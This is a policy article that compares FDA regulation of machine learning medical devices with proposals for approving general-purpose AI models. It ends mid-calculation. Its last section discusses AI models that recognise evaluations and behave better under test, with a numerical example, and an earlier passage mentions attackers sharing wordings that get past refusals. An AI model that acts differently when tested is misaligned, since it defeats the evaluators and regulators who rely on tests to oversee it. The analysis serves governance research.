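# Medical device machine learning practice as a template for governing general-purpose AI

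## How machine learning medical devices are regulated

A machine learning medical device is a product that uses a model trained on data to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Examples include software that looks for tumours on scans, monitors that pick up irregular heart rhythms, and programs that estimate a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether these products may go on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations on the agency's public list between 1995 and June 2026, more than 60% of them since the start of 2023.

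Since 2023, researchers, legislators and officials have proposed applying parts of this system to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. (Older texts call them "foundation models"; the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models.) Three device practices attract most of the interest. Regulators follow a device from design to withdrawal, which is called the lifecycle approach. They can approve a maker's planned updates in advance. They also expect the maker to measure how well people perform with the software, as well as how well the software performs alone. These practices were developed for products with one narrow, stated task. Because a general-purpose model has no such task, it is unclear how much of the system would work for it.

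Software that flags suspected findings on chest X-rays is a useful example of a machine learning medical device. One such product, qXR-PTX-PE, analyses adult chest X-rays for fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) and air around the lung (pneumothorax), according to its indications statement in the FDA database. It alerts a clinician to suspected cases, and the clinician can then open those images first.

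### Intended use

The intended use of a device (in EU and UK law, its intended purpose) is what the maker says the product is for, who it is for and in what setting. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance for software companies from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lists four elements: what the software does and where it fits in the medical workflow, which patients it covers, who operates it, and the physical and computing environment it runs in. UK law takes the purpose from the label, the instructions and the promotional material, and regulators read these as an objective observer would, so a medical claim made in advertising counts even if the manual leaves it out.

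This short statement determines whether device law applies. Software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a health problem. A company that sells an image model for sorting a teaching collection of X-rays is not selling a medical device, but it would be if it sold the same model to alert doctors to a collapsed lung.

The statement of intended use also determines a device's risk class and the evidence its maker must provide. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has separate entries for different kinds of software that read medical images. A chest X-ray product could fall under any of three of these entries, depending on what its maker claims it does.

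| What the maker says the software does | Limits on that claim | What the maker must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage: alerts clinicians to an urgent image | It does not mark a location on the image or take cases out of the queue | Triage works, for example because clinicians reach urgent images sooner |
| Marking: directs clinicians to a suspicious area | It does not triage, recommend a diagnosis or replace the radiologist's review | Clinicians read images better with it |
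| Detection and diagnosis: finds, locates and characterises a finding | It does not replace the clinician's full review | Readers detect or diagnose better with it, and those readers match the intended users in training, certification and experience |

All three sit in the same middle risk class, and the maker must also report how the software performs alone. All three could use the same neural network, but the company makes a different claim for each and so has to run a different experiment. The limits on what a product may do are also fairly tight. Under FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software, the product may give the clinician no information from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification.

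Finally, the statement defines the patient population for the test. The FDA indications statement for SmartChest, a second chest X-ray product, covers only frontal images from adults and from patients aged 18 to 21 whom clinicians treat as adults. Its maker must show that it works for those patients and views, and doesn't need evidence for small children. If a maker doesn't specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the widest possible group and expects evidence for all of it.

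The same guidance gives an invented example of how this can affect a company. The company builds software to help general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. Its data come from one centre of excellence, one type of scanner and specialist operators, and more than 80% of the patients are women. Reviewers notice that nobody has tested the software with general practitioners or on the scanners they own. The company has to run a new study and narrow the age range, which delays it by two years.

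Two of the MHRA's warnings are directly relevant to general-purpose AI. The first is a rule of thumb that if a maker cannot assemble clinical evidence or run a trial to show that a device does its job well enough, the device's stated purpose is probably inappropriate. The second is about products that combine several risk predictors, such as one for sepsis and one for cardiac arrest. Each module has a clear purpose, but the bundle has no overall purpose that a trial could assess, and the company needs evidence for every module. A general-purpose model resembles such a bundle, except that nobody can list its modules.

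### Risk classes and routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as surgical trays, pose so little risk that the FDA generally does not review them before sale. Class II devices range from surgical gloves to knee replacements and make up 99% of the devices the agency reviews, according to *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization*. Class III devices could cause severe harm. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute on applying FDA methods to foundation models, places products in this class if they are invasive, support life or may guide critical clinical decisions.

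A company can reach the market by three main routes:

- **Clearance by comparison**, or 510(k). The company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, the "predicate".
- **De Novo classification.** This route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new category, and later companies can use the device as their predicate.
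- **Premarket approval.** This is the most demanding route, for high-risk devices. The company must supply scientific evidence, including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

The more demanding review routes take longer. For AI devices authorised up to 2024, the median FDA review time was 134 days for devices assessed by comparison with an existing device, 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

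Almost all AI devices are authorised by the quick route, comparison with an earlier device. In Alshahrani's count, this route accounted for 96.2% of authorisations, De Novo for 2.5% and premarket approval for 1.3%. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that notifies stroke teams of a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan. That grant set up a product category for triage software, and 27 groups of manufacturers have since used comparison to obtain 85 further clearances in it. The requirements the FDA set for the first product shape what it expects of every later one. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced more than a third of the AI devices cleared in 2019–2021 to earlier devices that contained no machine learning. Comparison is the normal route for moderate-risk devices of every kind, so Alshahrani does not read its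 dominance as weak oversight in itself. But it does mean that most AI devices reach patients because they resemble older devices, without independent proof that they help.

Only about 2% of medical software is in the highest class, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. One of the two studies it cites, *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021), found that 3 of 222 AI devices in the United States had gone through premarket approval and that 2 of 240 in Europe belonged to the top European class, or roughly 1% in each case. Proposals to treat a frontier model like a class III device therefore borrow from a part of the system that has handled very few AI products. The part that has handled the most depends on having a similar predecessor.

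### Good Machine Learning Practice

In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA jointly issued ten guiding principles for machine learning devices, under the name Good Machine Learning Practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators align their rules, published its own version in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called the two sets "practically identical". In short form, the principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) are:

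1. Understand the intended use, and draw on several disciplines throughout the product's life.
2. Follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
3. Evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data and test data independent of each other.
5. Choose reference standards (the "right answers" for scoring) that fit the purpose.
6. Suit the model's design to the available data and the intended use.
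7. Assess how people and the AI perform together in the real setting, not just the device in isolation.
8. Test under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear, essential information.
10. Monitor models after release, and manage the risks of retraining them.

These principles are not binding. The IMDRF describes them as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. In their full wording, seven of the ten refer to the product's intended use, patients or setting. The other three cover good engineering, independent test data and monitoring. In 2025 the IMDRF added that generative AI makes a clear intended use more important. It also noted that a device maker who builds on a foundation model does not control where that model came from, and that the performance of such products is harder to demonstrate.

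The three practices that others want to export all have a footing in this list.

Regulators take a lifecycle approach throughout, and the chest X-ray example shows why. If a hospital replaces its scanners or starts to serve an older population, the software can become less accurate even though nobody has changed the code, and a test before release can't catch that. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) divides a device's life into eight steps: planning and design, data collection, model building, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, evaluation of real-world performance, and withdrawal. The steps form a loop, so if real-world evaluation shows a drop in performance, the maker may have to return to planning and validate the device again, even if the eventual remedy is only a new label.

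The draft also advises companies that build another company's general-purpose model into a device. They should check the supplier's credibility, the model's version history and how often it changes, and treat the model with the caution they already apply to software of unknown origin. One risk the draft lists is that a supplier's change to the model makes the device worse. The device maker remains responsible for a component that another company can alter. This is about as close as device regulators have come to the problem of governing general-purpose models. The draft is not regulation, and the IMDRF says it does not cover generative or adaptive models comprehensively.

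Predetermined change control plans build on the tenth principle. The maker of the X-ray software will want to retrain it on new images, and a new submission for every update would be slow. A plan describes the updates the maker may make and how it will test each one, and the FDA approves it in advance. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

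The seventh principle is to evaluate the human-AI team. An X-ray tool that performs well when tested alone can still do harm if tired doctors stop checking the images it doesn't flag, or do little good if they learn to ignore its alerts. The 2026 draft describes both problems, along with the gradual loss of clinical skill, and warns that some of these effects develop over time and may not appear in early testing.

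Practice lags well behind this principle. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 717 radiology devices and found that only 8% had been tested with a human in the loop and 5% had been tested prospectively, on cases collected as they arose instead of on old records. These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because the summaries vary in completeness and many radiology products only sharpen or reconstruct images, which gives the radiologist no advice to follow or ignore. Even so, human-AI evaluation in medicine is more what regulators recommend than what most companies have done.

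### Drugs and devices

People who call for "an FDA for AI" often conflate drug regulation with device regulation. A drug's trial results continue to apply after approval because the tablets a patient takes ten years later contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. Software changes, so the version of the X-ray tool on the hospital's machines may differ from the version in the clearance study, and someone has to show that the study's results still apply.

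Drug developers typically run three phases of human trials. The first involves fewer than 100 people, and the last involves up to 3,000 and can take as long as four years. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the FDA as accepting more uncertainty about risk for medical software than for drugs when it goes on sale, and relying more on monitoring afterwards.

Public discussion of FDA-style regulation of AI seldom distinguishes between the agency's rules for drugs and its rules for devices. In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told the US Senate that the first priority should be a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, and 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI accountability cited the agency as an inspiration. The Ada Lovelace Institute states that its account of FDA oversight borrows from both drugs and devices and simplifies where that helps. That is reasonable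 in an illustration but would cause trouble in a law. A drug-style approval would cover only the version that went through the trial, so a model whose developer revises it every few months fits the device pattern far better.

### AI rules outside medicine

Horizontal AI law sets rules for AI in all sectors, while device law covers one kind of product. The two can overlap, as in the EU, where a company that sells X-ray software has to comply with both the horizontal AI law and the medical device regulations.

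The EU AI Act of 2024 puts stricter duties on AI that poses a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the heaviest of these apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers can voluntarily sign the accompanying General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet the duties for general-purpose models. Signatories commit, for instance, to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do.

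Frontier safety policies are companies' own protocols for testing their most capable models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. These thresholds apply whatever the company says the model is for. The policies began as voluntary commitments in 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one.

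## The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to oversee foundation models like high-risk medical software

The fullest attempt to apply medical device oversight to general-purpose models is *Safe before sale*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2023. Merlin Stein, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, the institute's European policy lead, looked for a counterpart to each stage of the FDA's process in the development of a general-purpose model, and made 16 recommendations. They drew on a literature review and 20 interviews: nine with civil society organisations, six with specialists in medical software regulation, three with leading AI companies and two with AI evaluators and auditors. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that many interviewees may already have favoured FDA-style regulation, so the interviews are better evidence of how the FDA works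 than of whether its methods would suit AI.

### Where risks start and where they spread

The proposal distinguishes the point where a risk *originates*, or first arises, from the point where it *proliferates*, or spreads beyond anyone's control. Under the proposal, a regulator should place its approval decision, or "gate", between the two, when the risk is visible but can still be contained. This is fairly easy for drugs and devices, because the ways they cause harm are well understood and all begin when the product is released to users. Stein and Dunlop think the same is true even of medical software with many purposes.

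It is much harder to find the right point to address a risk from a general-purpose model. One of the institute's examples is the use of GPT-4 to write code for phishing, the theft of personal information through fake messages. The risk may have originated in training, when the model learned to write code, or at release, when the company let it answer such requests. It may have spread through the public chatbot, products built on the model, or a leaked copy. Other risks have no single origin. A model's racial stereotypes can come from the training data, the way staff cleaned the data, and what users ask for. Some risks stay hidden until somebody chooses a use. For example, software may treat groups of patients differently in a hospital than in a care home.

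The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes two regulatory gates. At the upstream gate, just before a developer makes a model widely available, a regulator would review the developer's own tests, outside audits and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. This review has to be exploratory because nobody can list the risks in advance. At the downstream gate, the existing regulators of each sector would approve risky uses one at a time, based on evidence suited to the setting. Both gates are needed because a flaw could spread to many products before a sector regulator saw it, and the upstream review wouldn't test the model where people actually use it.

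The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop of experts on the FDA, pharmaceuticals and AI, takes the opposite view on upstream oversight. It concludes that FDA methods work best on finished applications. Applying them to the underlying model raises "potentially intractable challenges", above all the need to identify possible harms in advance, and financial regulation of systemic risk may be a better guide.

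One of Stein and Dunlop's own examples supports that view. Gene editing, like a general-purpose model, has a very wide range of uses, so the FDA makes developers specify the intended use before it allows a human trial. The agency then judges a set of narrow products rather than the general technology. The upstream gate can still work despite this objection if the regulator tests for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, instead of trying to show that a model is safe in general. This is workable but much narrower than what the FDA does for a device.

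### The device practices and their counterparts

Most of the remaining proposals supply evidence for the two gates.

| FDA practice | What it does for a device | Proposed counterpart for a general-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management system | Documents the maker's decisions from design onwards | Records of what the training data contain and how staff collected and filtered them |
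| Unique device identifier | Lets investigators trace a faulty product | A register of the advanced chips that developers use for training |
| Agreed endpoints | Fix what a trial will measure before it starts | Audits that test a narrow hypothesis, and perhaps pass marks on benchmarks |
| Small, closely watched trials | Limit harm while risks are unclear | Release to vetted researchers, or a supervised trial in real conditions, before release to everyone |
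| Burden of proof on the maker | No sale without evidence of safety and efficacy | No wide release until the developer has satisfied the regulator |

Record-keeping transfers most easily, because researchers had already designed standard documents, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards, that a regulator could make compulsory. A device maker starts from users' needs and finishes with validation, a check that the product works in its intended setting. This part of the quality system is lost for general-purpose models, which have no such setting, so Stein and Dunlop suggest a risk assessment based on the uses the developer foresees. That is a weak substitute, because unforeseen uses are a large part of what worries them.

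The chip register is the proposal least like medical device practice. A device identifier is attached to the product, so when a patient is harmed, investigators can find the cause and the other affected units. A chip's number would identify only equipment used to train a model, so it wouldn't help anyone trace a harmful answer to the version of the model that produced it. A register would still show who is able to train a very large model, and could expose a training run that a developer had failed to report, which may be reason enough to have one. Another of the 16 recommendations, that companies building on a model should tell people which model it is, is closer to medical device practice.

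Setting endpoints before testing is good practice in any field, because it stops developers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. But the results are less informative for AI models than for medical devices. The endpoint for a heart stent might be a fall in the rate of major cardiac events, which is what patients care about. A benchmark score is a proxy for real-world harm, and Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that the field had no agreed standards for testing models upstream.

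Staged release limits the damage if a model turns out to be dangerous. It provides weaker evidence than a clinical trial, because trial patients are supposed to resemble later patients, whereas vetted researchers do not much resemble the public. Staged release also depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Once a company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so the company can no longer release the model in stages.

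Of all these changes, shifting the burden of proof would alter the developer's position most. In *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), a Tech Policy Press interview with Stein and Dunlop, Dunlop explained the point using the UK's AI Safety Institute. Developers had agreed to give that government body early access to their models, but the institute then had to find the risks. Under the FDA's approach, the developer would have to show that the model is safe before selling it. The AI Now Institute agrees that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, because the FDA's ability to act drops sharply afterward.

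A burden of proof needs a standard of proof, however, and here the proposal is thin. Until benchmarks mature, Stein and Dunlop would base approval on transparency and exploratory evidence. A developer could meet that requirement by handing over a thick file, and a regulator who wanted to refuse would have no agreed threshold to point to. In its early years the gate would work mainly as compulsory disclosure with a veto attached. They accept something like this, on the grounds that the FDA also learned what to ask for by reviewing products. (Whether approval can work at all under such conditions is the subject of Carpenter and Ezell's later test.)

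### The comparison with off-the-shelf software

Stein and Dunlop explain how the two gates would fit together by comparing general-purpose models to commercial off-the-shelf software, which is general software, such as an operating system, that a company buys and builds into its device. They say the FDA requires additional approval for such software in a severe-risk setting unless it is already approved for that setting. General-purpose models could be regulated the same way. Once a model had passed the upstream gate, companies could use it freely in ordinary products. A company that wanted to use it in a critical energy system would still need the energy regulator's approval, but would get it more easily because the model had already been reviewed.

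The FDA's practice only partly supports this. Under the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), reviewers assess the bought-in software "in the context of the overall medical device". The guidance describes no separate approval for an operating system that would carry over from one device to another. As in the IMDRF's later draft, the device maker stays responsible for a component it doesn't control. The maker has to name the exact version, test the device with it, and repeat the testing for every other version it lets customers use. For the riskiest devices, it should also show that the supplier's development methods were good enough. If it can't, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the component may be unsuitable.

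The precedent therefore strongly supports the downstream gate but gives little support to the upstream one. It also shows how hard the downstream company's job would be. General-purpose models change at least as quickly as device components, and the FDA warns that a component on sale today may be gone in two years and that its replacement can change a device's behaviour in ways that call for retesting the whole system.

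Under the same guidance, a supplier that doesn't want to reveal its methods to customers can send the details to the FDA in a confidential "master file", for use when a device maker applies. The arrangement would suit general-purpose models well, because a developer could file its training records and safety tests the same way. A hospital software company would then not have to vouch for a model whose training it never saw, and the developer would not have to reveal its secrets to every customer. This would also meet the AI Now Institute's minimum demand for enough documentation of the underlying model to let others evaluate applications built on it.

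### The blood-drawing arm

The paper illustrates device approval with an invented product, a neural network that finds a suitable vein in an image and guides a human or robotic arm to it. In the example, the software falls into the FDA's highest risk class. Its makers skip animal testing, which software of this kind would not usually need, and ask to run an observational study instead of a randomised trial. They test it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, aiming to prove 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times. No significant adverse events occur. After approval, the FDA reviews a 1% sample of patient data every six months and interviews patients and staff at a randomly chosen site.

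Stein and Dunlop give no statistics for this trial, but it is easy to work out what it could show. There are 750 patients. If the arm finds the vein in 98% of them, it fails 15 times, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.010

or about one percentage point either way. The true success rate probably lies between 97% and 99%. To show that it is above 98%, the company would need a better result than 98%, with no more than about seven failures. The formula also treats the patients as independent of one another, and patients at one site share staff and equipment. Even a slight correlation within sites (0.02, say) would widen the margin to about 1.4 points.

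The trial is much less informative about rare harm. If none of 750 patients is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as 1 in 250, at the same level of confidence. For a procedure as common as drawing blood, that would mean a lot of injuries. This is one reason the FDA keeps checking devices after approval.

This arithmetic depends on the intended use, which defines the population as patients who need blood drawn, a trial as one attempt, and success as reaching the vein. For a general-purpose model, none of these is fixed. One trial might be a single answer, a conversation or a week of work by an agent. The population would be everything people will ask of the model, including through products that don't exist yet. A developer can sample last month's conversations, but a new ability will attract new users, so the sample may not represent next month's conversations.

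General-purpose models also have no natural endpoint to measure. A 98% rate of correct answers could be excellent for film recommendations and terrible for drug doses, and an average across both means little. For severe misuse, even a precisely measured 98% refusal rate on dangerous requests offers little assurance, because attackers look for the 2% of wordings that work and then share them. To show that a serious accidental harm happens in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer would need about three million representative conversations without a case, and some way to recognise a case if it occurred.

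The trial design works again when the use is narrower. Stein and Dunlop suggest an observational study of a system that allocates doctors' time according to the symptoms patients describe. The population would be patients who contact those clinics, and a possible endpoint is whether urgent cases get seen in time. The study could easily run at 15 sites with 50 patients each, though it would probably need more because urgent cases are rare. However, its results would be evidence for the downstream gate. Nothing comparable exists for the upstream gate, where the best available evidence is a set of separate tests for separate dangers.

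### Conceded limits and the choice of the highest class

Cost is one of three main limits that Stein and Dunlop concede. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. Their remedies include reduced fees and regulatory help for small firms, as the European Medicines Agency offers. In the interview with Hendrix, Dunlop added that a large training run may already cost hundreds of millions, so the field tends towards a few big companies with or without regulation. That is a fair reply for developers of the largest models, but it doesn't address the cost to a small company that must pass the downstream approval gate.

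The paper also acknowledges that the FDA looks at a narrow range of risks. The agency checks whether a product does what its maker claims without endangering the people who use it, and is less good at catching harms that build up across a society. For instance, an algorithm that judged patients' needs by past spending systematically underrated the needs of Black patients, and a trial of a single product can miss that kind of fault. This limit is the most serious of the three for general-purpose models, whose risks the paper calls systemic because the models are used widely across the economy. To address it, the paper proposes public impact assessment and monitoring, which come from outside the FDA model.

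The third limit is dependence on industry for expertise, which creates conflicts of interest. The two institutes disagree about compulsory industry fees, which pay for about half of the FDA's budget. Stein and Dunlop want such fees as a way to keep the regulator independent of political decisions. The AI Now Institute accepts that fees fund the reviews properly but thinks they also give companies leverage, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the firms that pay.

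Another objection is that the paper bases its process on the one for class III devices, which very few AI products have gone through. All 168 devices in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers 2024 authorisations, were class II.

This weakens the paper's claim to offer a tested method, but it doesn't show that the paper chose the wrong class. The class depends on risk, so if a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid, the fairly low risk of most medical AI shouldn't affect how strictly regulators review that model. The common route would also be a bad fit, because it requires comparison with an earlier product that has the same intended use, and a general-purpose model has no such predecessor. Regulators also shouldn't rely on a new model's resemblance to the last one when the new model is far more capable.

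The common route is more useful for less dangerous systems. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, suggests that premarket notification, as used for class II devices, could be instructive for limited-risk AI, but warns that it might slow or discourage development. An AI product with one stated job, such as screening job applications, could reasonably use that route. The strict version makes sense only for the few models whose failures could be catastrophic, and *Safe before sale* does not settle how to identify them.

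### What lawmakers had adopted by late 2026

By late 2026, lawmakers in the EU and California had adopted several of the paper's recommendations on disclosure, but not its upstream gate. The EU AI Act requires developers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data, and notify the European Commission when a model's training passes a set amount of computing power. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. For some high-risk uses, the Act requires an assessment before sale, which resembles the downstream gate. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

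The paper had little chance to influence the European rules, because negotiators reached political agreement on them the month it came out. Dunlop told Hendrix at the time that he saw some of the FDA's approach in the planned code of practice, because developers and officials would work out together what counts as safe, much as a device maker and the FDA agree on endpoints. He worried that developers would end up drafting their own rules and that the code, which remains voluntary, would not bind them.

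Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's permission or an outside audit before releasing a general-purpose model. The proposals for declaring planned changes and reporting incidents have been pursued separately, partly because they can work without approval before release. In July 2024, the AI Now Institute wrote that any premarket enforcement in the United States seemed "like a distant prospect", and blamed a lack of political will.

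## Carpenter and Ezell's test of whether approval can work for frontier AI

The upstream gate in *Safe before sale* would work only if a regulator had good enough evidence to refuse a model. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard University asked what makes refusal workable in medicine and whether frontier AI offers the same conditions. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a book on the FDA's power over drugs. Their 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, finds that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly for now. They judge the two biggest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

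### How testing and the veto reinforce each other

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many rules contain only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results, but no official could block a release because of them.

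Joining the two halves changes how firms behave. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company thinks there is a 60% chance that its new product is safe. It will make $100 million if it sells a safe product and lose $50 million if it sells a harmful one. If it sells without testing, it can expect to make

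0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = $40 million.

With a perfect test, the company would sell only a safe product and could expect 0.6 × 100 = $60 million, minus the cost of the test. Without regulation, it would pay at most $20 million for that test. If a regulator blocks all untested products, it would pay up to $60 million, because it would otherwise earn nothing.

By the same calculation, the arrangement can fail in two ways. If the regulator accepted a test that every product passes, the company would still pay up to $40 million for it, and nobody would learn anything. The company will also spend less on tests if less of its profit depends on approval. A drug company can do little with an unapproved drug, whereas an AI developer can use an unapproved model inside its own business.

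The veto also lets the regulator decide how firms run their tests. In an episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast (2025), Carpenter said that without the FDA as a "veto player" there would be fewer randomised trials and probably less rigorous evidence that drugs work. Drug companies also have a longer-term incentive to keep the regulator's good opinion. They make most of their money from their newest drugs, so even a very profitable company has future products to consider. This part of the theory probably carries over well to AI, because developers depend at least as heavily on a stream of new models.

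### The conditions that medicine meets

Approval also depends on a good deal that the regulator doesn't control. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions:

| Condition | How medicine meets it |
| --- | --- |
| An identifiable product | A drug is a particular molecule, and the law defines categories such as class III devices |
| Identifiable firms | Development is costly, patents need an owner, and one "sponsor" submits the application |
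| Known, measurable harms | Researchers know most of what can go wrong, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it does |
| Visible testing | Firms register a drug with the FDA before they try it on people, and outside clinics and scientists take part |
| Visible development | Insurers pay only for recognised treatments, so a secret product has few buyers |
| A supportive industry structure | There are few enough firms to supervise, and doctors have professional duties of their own |

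Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms, though they say there is no proof. They also admit that the picture is simplified because, for example, people buy dietary supplements and grow cannabis for their health outside the system.

The first condition is already hard to meet for medical software, because the maker can change the software after approval. But a retrained X-ray tool keeps its intended use, reading the same kind of image for the same kind of patient, so a regulator can repeat the old test on the new version. A frontier model has no such fixed task.

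### Products that change and can be stolen

After a developer releases a model, other people alter it. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools or attempt a task many times. Either change can affect how dangerous the model is. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. But a new model that is nearly identical to an old one might not need a full review.

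The blurred boundary also makes evidence harder to combine. A regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of hip patients because they all have the same implant. If one company's fine-tuned copy of a model causes an accident, it isn't obvious what a regulator can conclude about another company's copy.

Lawmakers have so far dealt with the question by setting thresholds for training computation. Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 used the same number in 2025. This makes it fairly clear which models the law covers, but doesn't settle whether two versions of a model are the same product. Such thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By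 late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outscored it on a widely used set of exam questions.

AI also differs from medicine in the risk posed by theft. A drug that never reaches the market endangers few people, but an unreleased model is a computer file, and a thief who copies it has the complete model. Requiring approval just before release could therefore come too late. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should also have to approve large training runs, or the data centres where they take place.

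### Who builds the models, and who can watch them

In 2024 it was unclear how many developers a regulator would face. Carpenter and Ezell thought that rising costs might leave a few dominant firms, but that better algorithms and cheap modifications might let many small firms compete. As of late 2026, both have partly happened. The most capable models come from a small group of companies that a regulator could easily identify, and METR's comparison of frontier safety policies covered only twelve companies. But the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only months behind.

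A veto would therefore mainly delay access to a dangerous ability. If a regulator refused a model because it was too good at finding security flaws, an open-weight model with the same ability might well appear within a year, perhaps from a country with no such regulator. The delay could still be very valuable if people used it to fix the flaws.

Frontier training is hard to hide because it needs huge data centres and a lot of money. Salvador therefore rates secret training as a "shallow" problem, partly because US law already required owners of the largest computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. That requirement came from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the problem is now somewhat deeper than the rating suggests.

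Other countries' rules matter more for AI than for drugs, since a dangerous model can spread across borders immediately. Developers might also move to the country with the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell find some encouragement in the history of drug regulation, where European countries once required weaker evidence than the United States but later moved towards the American standard.

Testing is harder to observe than training. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send them hundreds of figures every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for AI developers, who are reluctant to share information and may not document all their internal tests. (Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the studies they promise after approval.)

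Governments have since built some capacity to test AI models. In the last episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast, Amanda Craig Deckard, a policy director at the company, praised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and an international network of similar institutes for testing models in partnership with industry. These bodies give officials experience they lacked in 2023. But the institutes can't veto a model's release, so a developer has much less reason to run an expensive test for them than a drug company has to run one for the FDA.

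### Harms without known probabilities

Carpenter and Ezell consider the mismatch in harms perhaps the most important. In theory, a drug could go wrong in endless ways, but in practice the list is manageable. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers know how to detect liver damage, how often to expect it and how it tends to progress, so a regulator can weigh the risk against the benefit.

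People can be ignorant of frontier AI's harms in two ways. Sometimes they can name a possible harm but can't give it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. At other times they can't name the harm, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has thought of it. Red teaming helps more with the first kind of ignorance. It resembles the stress tests that regulators use to see whether a bank would survive a crisis. The stress tests done before the 2008 financial crash didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

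There has been some progress on naming harms since 2024. Most frontier safety policies now set capability thresholds, such as for biological weapons, and a regulator could test whether a model reaches them. But the test would only show what the model can do, while the probability of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out and what other obstacles they face.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible regulation, because people would respond to the danger as it developed.

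### Models that recognise tests

Carpenter and Ezell briefly mention another worry, that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. This worry deserves more weight now, because researchers have since found that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but a regulator can no longer assume that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use.

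No conventional medical device has this problem. Doctors may take extra care during a trial, but the X-ray software processes an image in the same way whether or not the image is part of a study. A bigger trial therefore gives a better estimate of how the software performs. For a model that recognises tests, it may not. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real sessions. It recognises 80% of tests, and in those it does something dangerous only 0.1% of the time. The testers would measure a rate of

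0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%,

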